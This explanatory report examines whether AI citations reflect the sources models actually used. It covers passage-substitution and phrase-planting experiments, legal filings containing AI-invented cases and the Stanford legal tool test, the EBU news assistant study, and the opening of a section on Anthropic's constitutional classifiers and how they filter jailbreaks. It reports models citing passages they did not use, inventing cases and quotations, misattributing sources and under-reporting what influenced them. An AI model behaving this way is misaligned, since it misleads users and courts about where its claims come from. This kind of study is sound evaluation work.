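Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also be to a document that had a causal influence on the statement. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the search returns two documents. Document 1 names Berlin as the capital, while document 2 only praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and can arrive at its citation in several ways:

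- It takes the answer from document 1 and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
- It knows the answer from training and cites document 1 because it agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful.
- It knows the answer from training and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there. The citation is neither.

A model may take its answer from document 1, or it may reach the answer some other way and cite document 1 because it matches. Both processes can produce the same sentence with the same label. A support checker compares only that sentence with the document, so it gives the same verdict in both cases. Restricting the model to existing labels doesn't distinguish them either, since document 1 exists in both. To tell them apart, researchers change the passages and observe the effect on the output.

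### Replacing a number in every passage

For *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge gave six small open models 800 questions from ASQA, a public collection of factual questions, with five retrieved passages each. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and cites passages.
2. Software finds a number, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it with a false one throughout the passages. It skips numbers that also appear in the question.
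3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passages.
4. If the new answer has the false number, the model used the passages. If it has the original number, the model answered from memory, because that number is no longer in its input.

When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. That answer is false but came from the passages. When the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model gave the correct year, 1977, but cited three passages that no longer contained it.

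| Model | Answers from memory | Share | Memory answers with a citation | Passage-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
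| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four largest models included citations about as often when they answered from memory as when they answered from the passages, so readers can't use the presence of a citation to determine where an answer came from. The share of memory answers rose with size in the Qwen family, although the differences among the three largest Qwen models could be due to chance. Llama's share was almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model, which suggests that training matters as well as size.

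The totals leave out answers that contained neither number, which made up between 19% and 24% of cases. The test also covers only claims with a number that software can replace. About 70% of the ASQA answers had such a number, but only about 17% of the answers in a collection of longer explanations did.

### How the edits affect the result

The first version of the experiment replaced the number in the text of each passage but not in its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore say that the games took place in 2029. If the model took 2016 from the title, the software counted the answer as coming from memory. Abbas and colleagues discovered the mistake when people checked a sample of the labels. Correcting it lowered the share of answers attributed to memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

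The result also depends on how far the software moves a date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B, answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used in the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date 150 years off may have read the passage and judged it wrong, so tests with larger changes partly measure good judgment. Tests with the smallest change best indicate how models behave in ordinary use.

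Qwen2.5-14B sometimes flagged the altered passages as possibly wrong. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that date but added that "this could be an error in the provided information". It added such a warning in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so once. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they report the false number. Excluding them would raise the larger model's share of memory answers from 13.3% to 20.0%. Even when the dates moved by only two to five years, the larger model added a warning in 43 cases. More capable models may detect such edits more often, which would make their behaviour in the test a poorer guide to how they use unaltered passages.

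All these figures come from cases in which the model's memory and the passages conflict. Normally they agree, and then it is less clear what "using" a passage means. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B gave the original number for 220 of 425 claims, so it did not need the passages for those claims. It still switched to the false number in 191 of the 220 when the passages contained it. The passages had no influence on 52% of the claims if influence means that the answer would be different without them, and no influence on about 8% if it means that the answer follows the passages when they change. Wallat and colleagues' definition does not specify which test to use.

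The experiment also doesn't show which passage the model used. The software changes the number in all five passages at once, so a model that took the number from passage 3 but cited passage 1 still counts as having used the passages. Removing one passage at a time can instead miss a passage the model did use. If two passages contain the same number, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so neither appears to have influenced it.

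### Looking for memory answers without a second run

Rerunning every question with altered passages would be too expensive for most products, so Abbas and colleagues tried to identify memory answers from scores alone. The table shows how often each method rated a randomly chosen memory answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage-based one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Method | Range across the six models |
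|---|---|
| Entailment model, using the passage that fits best | 45% to 55% |
| Removing one passage at a time | 54% to 67% |
| Comparing the whole sentence's probability with and without the passages | 60% to 73% |
| Comparing the model's certainty about the number with and without the passages | 70% to 88% |

The entailment model did no better than chance, and three others gave similar results. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalization, since a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation works for unaltered passages but not for this test, because the software had removed the original number from every passage. A good support checker should have detected that the answer gave 1977 and the passages gave 1952. The entailment models' failure therefore shows a separate weakness in detecting wrong numbers.

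The most successful method runs the model over its answer twice, with and without the passages, and compares how certain it is where it writes the number. The passages make the model much more certain if it didn't learn the film's year in training, but change little if it did, because it is already fairly certain without them. Scores taken only with the passages were useless because the passages make the model certain in either case.

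This comparison is still too weak to use in practice. It detects what the model learned in training, but a model often follows the passages even when it has already learned the fact, as Qwen2.5-7B did for those 191 claims. Among claims whose numbers the model had already learned, the success rate fell to 65%. The method also depends on being given the number to examine. When it had to search the whole answer, its success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 67%. Even with the number given, at most 45% of its flags were right for any of the six models.

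### Copying four words into another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by copying a short phrase from a model's answer into a passage that did not support it, then asking the question again. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model with special training for citing sources. When they added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage for the statement in 12% of cases. When they added it to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, the model cited it in 57% of cases.

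*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B on four collections of about 500 questions each. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Software then copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The software then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input. Citations changed in this way for 14.8%, 14.0% and 9.1% of sentences in three collections, and for 2.9% in the fourth, which used ordinary web pages instead of Wikipedia.

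Such counts need a control, because the model might cite the altered passage even without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so:

effect of the words = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

For a passage the model had not cited, the second term is zero. Taking the four words out restores the original input, and because the model always picks the most probable token, it repeats its original answer. For a passage from an unrelated question, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the second term, which was about 0.2%.

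The control makes a large difference when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited the passage in 100% of cases, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that it already cited. With them, it cited the passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. That would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control, but the added words reduced the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. When only citations for the copied sentence are counted, the words increased the rate by 11 to 20 points.

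Wallat and colleagues had no such control, but this probably doesn't explain their 57%, since the control for uncited passages is zero. Two other differences may explain it. Command R+ attaches citations to phrases of a few words, so the copied phrase was often the entire cited statement, and Wallat and colleagues counted only the runs in which that statement reappeared.

The planting experiments show that a few matching words can determine the citation, but neither shows that the answer came from memory. The model may have read the article about Ledger both times and then attached the wrong label. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, that the model was told to answer from the passages and the words were in the passage it cited. They did not check by hand how often this reading applies. It is unconvincing in the Ledger case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" does not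 identify his role.

### Training on correct answers

Many developers train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which software compares the final answer with a reference answer and rewards the model if they match. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations. They used Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. The table shows how often the four copied words moved a citation.

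| Question collection | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, because an agent gets the full reward for a right answer even when it cites the wrong passage.

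The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from training. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, which they had learned to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. Search-R1's figures cover only the questions it answered in the required format.

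Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the copied-words test to training and penalizing the model whenever its citation moves. In related work, *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to cite table cells, with a faithfulness score as part of the reward. Without that score in the reward, one 7-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117. The model still cited real cells in the right format, but chose them almost at random. The score probably measures whether the cells support the answer, so it is unclear whether such training also makes models use the cells they cite.

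### Inside one model

A model's citation could change without its answer changing if partly separate internal processes produce the two. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for such a separation in the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the internal values of one component at a time from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

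The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. An early layer marks the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this mark on to the same word in the question. Parts of the middle and late layers then combine it with other signals. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, swapping the internal values at its word "Uganda" between the runs was enough to restore or remove the citation.

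The values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most important, though they should have been if the citation depended on how the model had found the answer. Van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the relevant components by 20%. The model then added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers remained about as accurate.

These results fit the Ledger example, in which a matching name and a few other words were enough to attract the citation. But van Dort and Heuss studied one model, mostly with a single short document per question. They did not trace how the model finds its answers, so they could not establish how much answering and citing overlap.

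### Evidence from larger models

Apart from Command R+, all the models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Tests of larger commercial models measure how the models respond to false or influential text but don't score their citations.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave several models questions about news events, together with a passage that supported a false answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 92.0% of events that happened after its training data ended, but for only 42.7% of earlier events, many of which it had learned about in training. With a prompt to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 74.8% of the earlier events. How often a model answers from memory therefore depends on the facts in question and the instructions, as well as on the model.

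*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced a search engine with software that returned only false documents. GPT-5 mini still answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly, so it must have relied on memory. It got almost none right on BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of obscure questions that models can rarely answer from memory.

A model could also report what influenced its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested such reports in eleven leading commercial and open models, with user-suggested answers rather than retrieved passages. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but rarely without it. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

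Zhou and colleagues then trained small models on examples labelled by this removal test. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 49%, no better than guessing, to 86%. Training it to mention the influence in its reasoning failed because the acknowledgment didn't carry over to the final answer. The successful training included retrieved passages, so a similar method might improve citations.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that chat assistants in public use take nearly all the web addresses they cite from search results, and at most about 5% from the model's memory. This doesn't show that the pages affected the answers. The substitution test needs only a model's answers, so researchers could run it on commercial assistants. Until they do, the rate of post-rationalization in the strongest models remains unknown.

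### Whether readers should care

Many readers don't need to know how a model produced a sentence. A tenant who wants to know when her rent is due can open the lease at the cited clause and read the date. If the clause supports the answer, it doesn't matter to her whether the model used it to write the answer. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test likewise requires only that the source support the sentence.

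A source found after the model has answered is weaker evidence for the answer, because the model may have chosen it because it agrees. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from memory and gets 800 right. It then searches the web for pages that agree with it, and finds one for 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Now 760 right answers and 100 wrong ones have a supporting citation, so 88% of the cited answers are right, compared with 80% of all the answers. If the pages had been chosen without regard to the answer, they might still support 95% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones. Then 760 of 780 cited answers, or 97%, would be right.

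Both kinds of citation pass a support check, but a reader who sees one agreeing page can't tell how many others the model skipped. The bias should be smaller in ordinary RAG, where software retrieves a few passages before the model answers and the model can choose only among those.

A citation can be more convincing when the model would have given the same answer without the passage, because its memory and the passage may be two separate sources that agree. But if the model learned the fact from the same Wikipedia article that the search returned, there is only one source.

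The objection is therefore strongest for a single authoritative document such as the lease, where there are no other sources to choose from and the text settles the question. It is weaker for medical or historical questions on the open web, where a determined search can find support for many false claims. Even with a single document, a model that answers from memory can give an outdated answer when the text changes. If a hospital lowers the maximum dose in its guideline, the model may still give the old dose and cite the new guideline. Readers will notice the error only if they open the guideline.

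## Sources in use: legal research tools and news assistants

Judges and their staff routinely look up the cases that lawyers cite, so court records show how citations fail in practice. Two large studies, one on legal research products and the other on news assistants, add evidence from experts who read AI answers along with their sources.

### Four rules for a legal citation

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments in a brief, a written submission to the court. A sound citation follows four rules, each harder to check than the last.

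| Rule | Example of a violation | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists. | *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT invented | Database lookup |
| The quotation is in it. | A sentence in quotation marks that the court never wrote | Text match |
| The case supports the proposition. | A brief says a court reversed a penalty that it upheld | Legal judgment |
| The case is still good law. | An answer relies on a ruling that a higher court has overturned | Database lookup, then legal judgment |

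In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing seven invented cases, including one called *Varghese*. The volume and page number given for *Varghese* led to a different, real case, as Elrod (2026) recalls in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a US federal appeals court ruling. A lookup therefore has to compare the name as well as the number. When the judge in *Mata* questioned the cases, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents. The opinion text used to check a citation therefore has to come from an independent collection.

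Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) describes a free lookup from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its own collection. A citation that the lookup can't find may still be real, because no collection is complete. Searching by name can also make a fake case seem real, since a search for the invented *Varghese* may find *Mata*, the real decision that exposed it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the commercial database Lexis has begun to put a notice on real decisions that mention "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

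A text match can show whether a quotation is in the case, but it has to allow for the brackets and ellipses lawyers use to mark changes. An omission can also reverse the meaning, for example if an ellipsis replaces the word "not". In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations in one brief, which attributed 15 to real cases and one to an opponent's brief. A lookup of case names would not have caught any of them. Software that copies quotations from the source would have prevented all 16.

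The same brief broke the support rule four times. It cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when the court had upheld it. Anyone who reads *Lewis* can see that mistake, but other questions of support are open to argument. If a court once let a tenant leave early because of mould, lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether that decision helps a tenant who complains of noise. An LLM judge could flag citations for a lawyer to read, but it would miss some bad ones and flag some good ones.

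To find out whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. A citator may show that a court overturned a case, but a lawyer still has to work out whether it overturned the part that matters. A citator can also miss indirect problems. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) describes an answer about abortion law from the research product Lexis+ AI. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But it relied on that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, so a citator entry for *Reynolds* would not have revealed the mistake.

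### Six nonexistent cases in Mississippi

Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. In late 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock could not find some of the cases that the two sides had cited. She ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the cases and explain themselves at a hearing in January. All of them admitted that they had not checked the citations. The Northern District of Mississippi's order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, dated 8 June 2026, lists six nonexistent cases in three briefs, four cited by the city and two by Withers.

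Several safeguards had already failed:

- Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, anyone who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, after a reasonable inquiry. Each brief carried the signatures of two lawyers.
- The lead lawyers came from other states, so each needed a local lawyer who shared responsibility for the case. Withers's local lawyer discussed drafts with her colleague but didn't check the citations. The city's local lawyer had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he hadn't read, and she did so again.
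- The law firm of the city's lead lawyer had a written policy that required lawyers to check the output of its AI research software. She ignored it. By her own account, the firm had bought software built for the states where it usually worked, which did not include Mississippi.

Withers's lead lawyer had used a drafting program called First Drafts for about six months. She said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but the judge didn't believe her. Two months after the hearing, in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, she filed two documents that cited nonexistent cases and statutes.

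The city's lead lawyer argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were not. Aycock called this irrelevant, quoting an earlier ruling that described such a result as "a stroke of pure luck". She warned that leniency would encourage confident lawyers to skip the check. For the court, a true statement with an invented case still breaks the rule. Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win their lawsuits despite invented citations because they were right on the merits.

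Aycock fined the lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred both from her district for two years. She fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each. She also removed all four from the case and referred them for possible discipline. She had already cancelled the trial, and the clients had to find new lawyers.

After the judge's first order, Withers's local lawyer checked every citation his side had filed since the case moved to Mississippi. She found a fake quotation, more misstatements of law and another document that cited one of the invented cases. The same check before filing would have prevented the problem.

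Some courts now want lawyers to promise explicitly that they have done this. Florida requires anyone who signs a filing to confirm that every cited authority exists and is cited accurately, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). The appeals court in *Fletcher* considered a similar rule in 2024 but dropped it because existing rules already made lawyers responsible for accuracy. The Mississippi lawyers had already made this kind of promise by signing their filings. An automatic lookup at filing would guard better against invented cases because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

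### What a count of court decisions means

Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database includes decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that a party had relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. The database doesn't try to list every fake citation.

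Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in a copy from October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, but only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. The entries are also of little use for telling which tools fail most often, because 466 of them list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

Different inclusion rules can produce very different totals. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. These included AI-written witness statements as well as invented law. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which covers the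 whole UK and includes suspected cases, had reached 100 the month before.

No one knows how many court filings were written with AI or how many of those contain invented citations, so an error rate cannot be calculated. The database leaves out invented citations that no one noticed or that a judge ignored. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That ratio does not measure how often AI-written briefs contain invented citations, because many of the court cases may have involved no AI, and no one checked every citation in the rest.

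Trends are also hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may be writing about the problem less often. Decisions also arrive late. The Mississippi order, for example, came seven months after the first of the briefs. A total of 376 could mean that courts caught 94% of 400 bad filings, or fewer than 4% of 10,000.

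Errors may also increasingly break rules that are harder to check. Elrod writes that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. If so, the number of detected errors could fall while the number of bad citations stayed the same.

### The Stanford test of legal research products

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, measured error rates by checking every answer from three products that search legal databases before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They also tested GPT-4 without a database. They published their plan and questions in advance so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results.

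The 202 questions consisted of:

- 80 general research questions, some from practice exams for lawyers;
- 70 about a particular place or time, including overturned cases and points on which courts disagree;
- 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from a solar panel.

The researchers first judged whether each answer was correct, then whether the citations in the correct answers supported those answers. Their example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

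| Answer | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The product declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

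"Grounded" has a stricter meaning here than in most computer science. An answer that faithfully repeats a retrieved case from the wrong state counts as misgrounded, because that case doesn't govern the question. The researchers coded grounding only for correct answers, so the results don't show how many false answers faithfully followed a source, as the answer about *Casey* seems to have done.

The table gives the published results, with some shares worked out from the others.

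| Product | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | about 17% | more than 60% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave roughly three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI searches a smaller collection of guides instead of all case law, which may explain why it so often failed to give a full answer. All three tools tested hallucinated less often than GPT-4. If 17% of answers contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

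These rates depend on the mix of questions. The researchers wanted the questions to represent real legal research, but they also included kinds known to cause trouble. A lawyer who mostly asks about settled law might see fewer errors.

Before the study, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Whether such claims are true depends on the rule used to define a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case that a different judge had decided. The link worked, so the citation was hallucination-free if the rule requires only that the case exist. By that standard, the researchers point out, a product that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be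 hallucination-free.

### Evidence on newer legal products

The scores are out of date because the vendors have changed their products since 2024. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason. It also mentions *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which an appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that errors still reach courts, but a single brief can't establish how often.

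Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, has tested newer models on writing briefs. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking that the cited cases exist would catch none of these errors. Some of them don't break any of the four citation rules, since a brief can cite every case correctly and still omit the client's best argument.

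### News assistants in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger test of general assistants. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The broadcasters' journalists then graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added.

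They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited page doesn't support, missing sources, and false statements about where information came from.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
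| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's poor result came more from how it handled sources than from inaccuracy. About 42% of its answers contained no link to a specific page. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, compared with at most 4% for each of the others. In one answer about the Los Angeles fires, it repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

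The wording of the questions may have contributed to the false credits. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have credited the requested outlet without using its reporting. People who ask without such a request might see fewer false credits.

Three of the legal rules have close counterparts in news. Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced links to pages that didn't exist. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity, for example, quoted a union leader as saying that members could not withstand "drastic pay reductions", when the BBC article had "savage pay cuts". Some answers broke the support rule with what the Finnish broadcaster Yle calls "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't back up the claims.

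A news article, like a court ruling, can be accurate when published and misleading later. Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", and cited a BBC article from 2006. A checker that compares the sentence with the article could pass it. In another answer, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and also gave the date of his death.

The graders knew their own organizations' reporting well, which helped them spot claims wrongly attributed to it. They also had a stake in the result, since the broadcasters want AI companies to link to their work more prominently. Some criteria, such as whether an answer gave enough context, depend partly on the grader's judgment.

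The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). That drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be. The second round also used free versions of some assistants instead of paid ones and a partly different set of questions, so the comparison shows only a general direction. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

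The closest evidence on long research reports is the earlier comparison of AI conclusions with Cochrane's medical reviews, but that comparison did not check the reports' citations.

### Graders, link checks and court records

These kinds of evidence cover different rules and different numbers of citations.

| Method | What it covers | Rules it can test | Does it give an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
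| Automatic checks | Potentially every citation | Existence, and quotations if the full text is available | Yes, for those rules |
| Expert graders | A chosen set of answers | All four | Yes, for those questions and product versions |
| Court records | Errors that a court noticed and discussed | Any rule the court examined | No |

Automatic checks work better for law than for news. Published decisions keep their volume and page numbers, while web pages move or disappear, so a dead link doesn't prove that an assistant invented it. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worries that readers who follow an invented link to its site will make the reverse mistake and conclude that it has quietly removed an article.

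Of these methods, only expert grading can measure how often an answer with a working link is wrong or badly supported. It is slow, and the products may change before the results appear. Court records document mistakes made in real work, as well as the behaviour of the people who were supposed to check. A test of the software alone could not have shown that two lawyers would sign each Mississippi brief without opening the cases.

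Researchers could combine the methods to find the missing error rate for court filings. They could draw briefs at random from public archives, have software look up every citation, and ask lawyers to read a smaller sample of the cited cases. This would measure how often briefs break each rule, whether or not a judge notices. To get a separate rate for AI-assisted briefs, researchers would also need to know which briefs lawyers wrote with AI, and the briefs often don't disclose that.

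## A rule against dangerous content: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A lawyer can check a citation by reading the case, but there is no equivalent document for checking whether content is dangerous. Anthropic forbids its Claude models to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It enforces this rule with constitutional classifiers, which are models trained to recognize forbidden content, and with software that blocks whatever they flag. Most of the published measurements of this system come from Anthropic itself.

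### Where ordinary science ends

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives an easy example in which the rule allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Most of biology and chemistry lies between these extremes, and three things determine whether the rule allows a request.

Whether content is dangerous depends partly on how detailed it is. School textbooks explain in general terms why a chemical is poisonous, but they don't give instructions for purifying it or making it in bulk. No particular sentence marks the change from general explanation to dangerous instructions.

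Another is purpose, which the text may not reveal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Even the person asking may not know the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive science.

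Whether an answer counts as "serious help" depends on what people can already find elsewhere and on how capable the model is. An answer that repeats an encyclopedia adds little to anyone's abilities. Anthropic's earlier safeguards mainly kept novices from recreating known weapons. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic widened the rule to cover much of professional biology, because the model outperforms experts on some tasks.

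### The 2025 design

Anthropic therefore specifies the rule as a list of examples instead of a definition. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company turns the list into a working filter:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
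2. A model without safety training writes requests of every kind on the list, along with harmless and harmful replies.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its safety rules.
4. Engineers add a large collection of harmless requests, so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like.
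5. They train one classifier to judge the user's input and another to judge the model's output.

The output classifier works while the model writes. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, and software stops the reply as soon as an estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates after four successive tokens would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.61 and 0.30. The reply ends at the third token, even though the fourth would have lowered the estimate. A reply of T tokens gets through only if

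max(p₁, p₂, ..., p_T) ≤ threshold

where p₁ is the estimate after the first token, and so on. A single high estimate is enough to end a harmless reply, so the training gradually shifts from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest one so far.

The classifier learns what to block from training examples and has no exact list of forbidden tokens, unlike the grammar in constrained decoding. The constitution guides those examples, but nobody can tell from it what the trained classifier will do with a new sentence.

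### Three tests in 2025

Anthropic tested the method in three ways, and the results are easy to mix up because they don't all belong to the same system.

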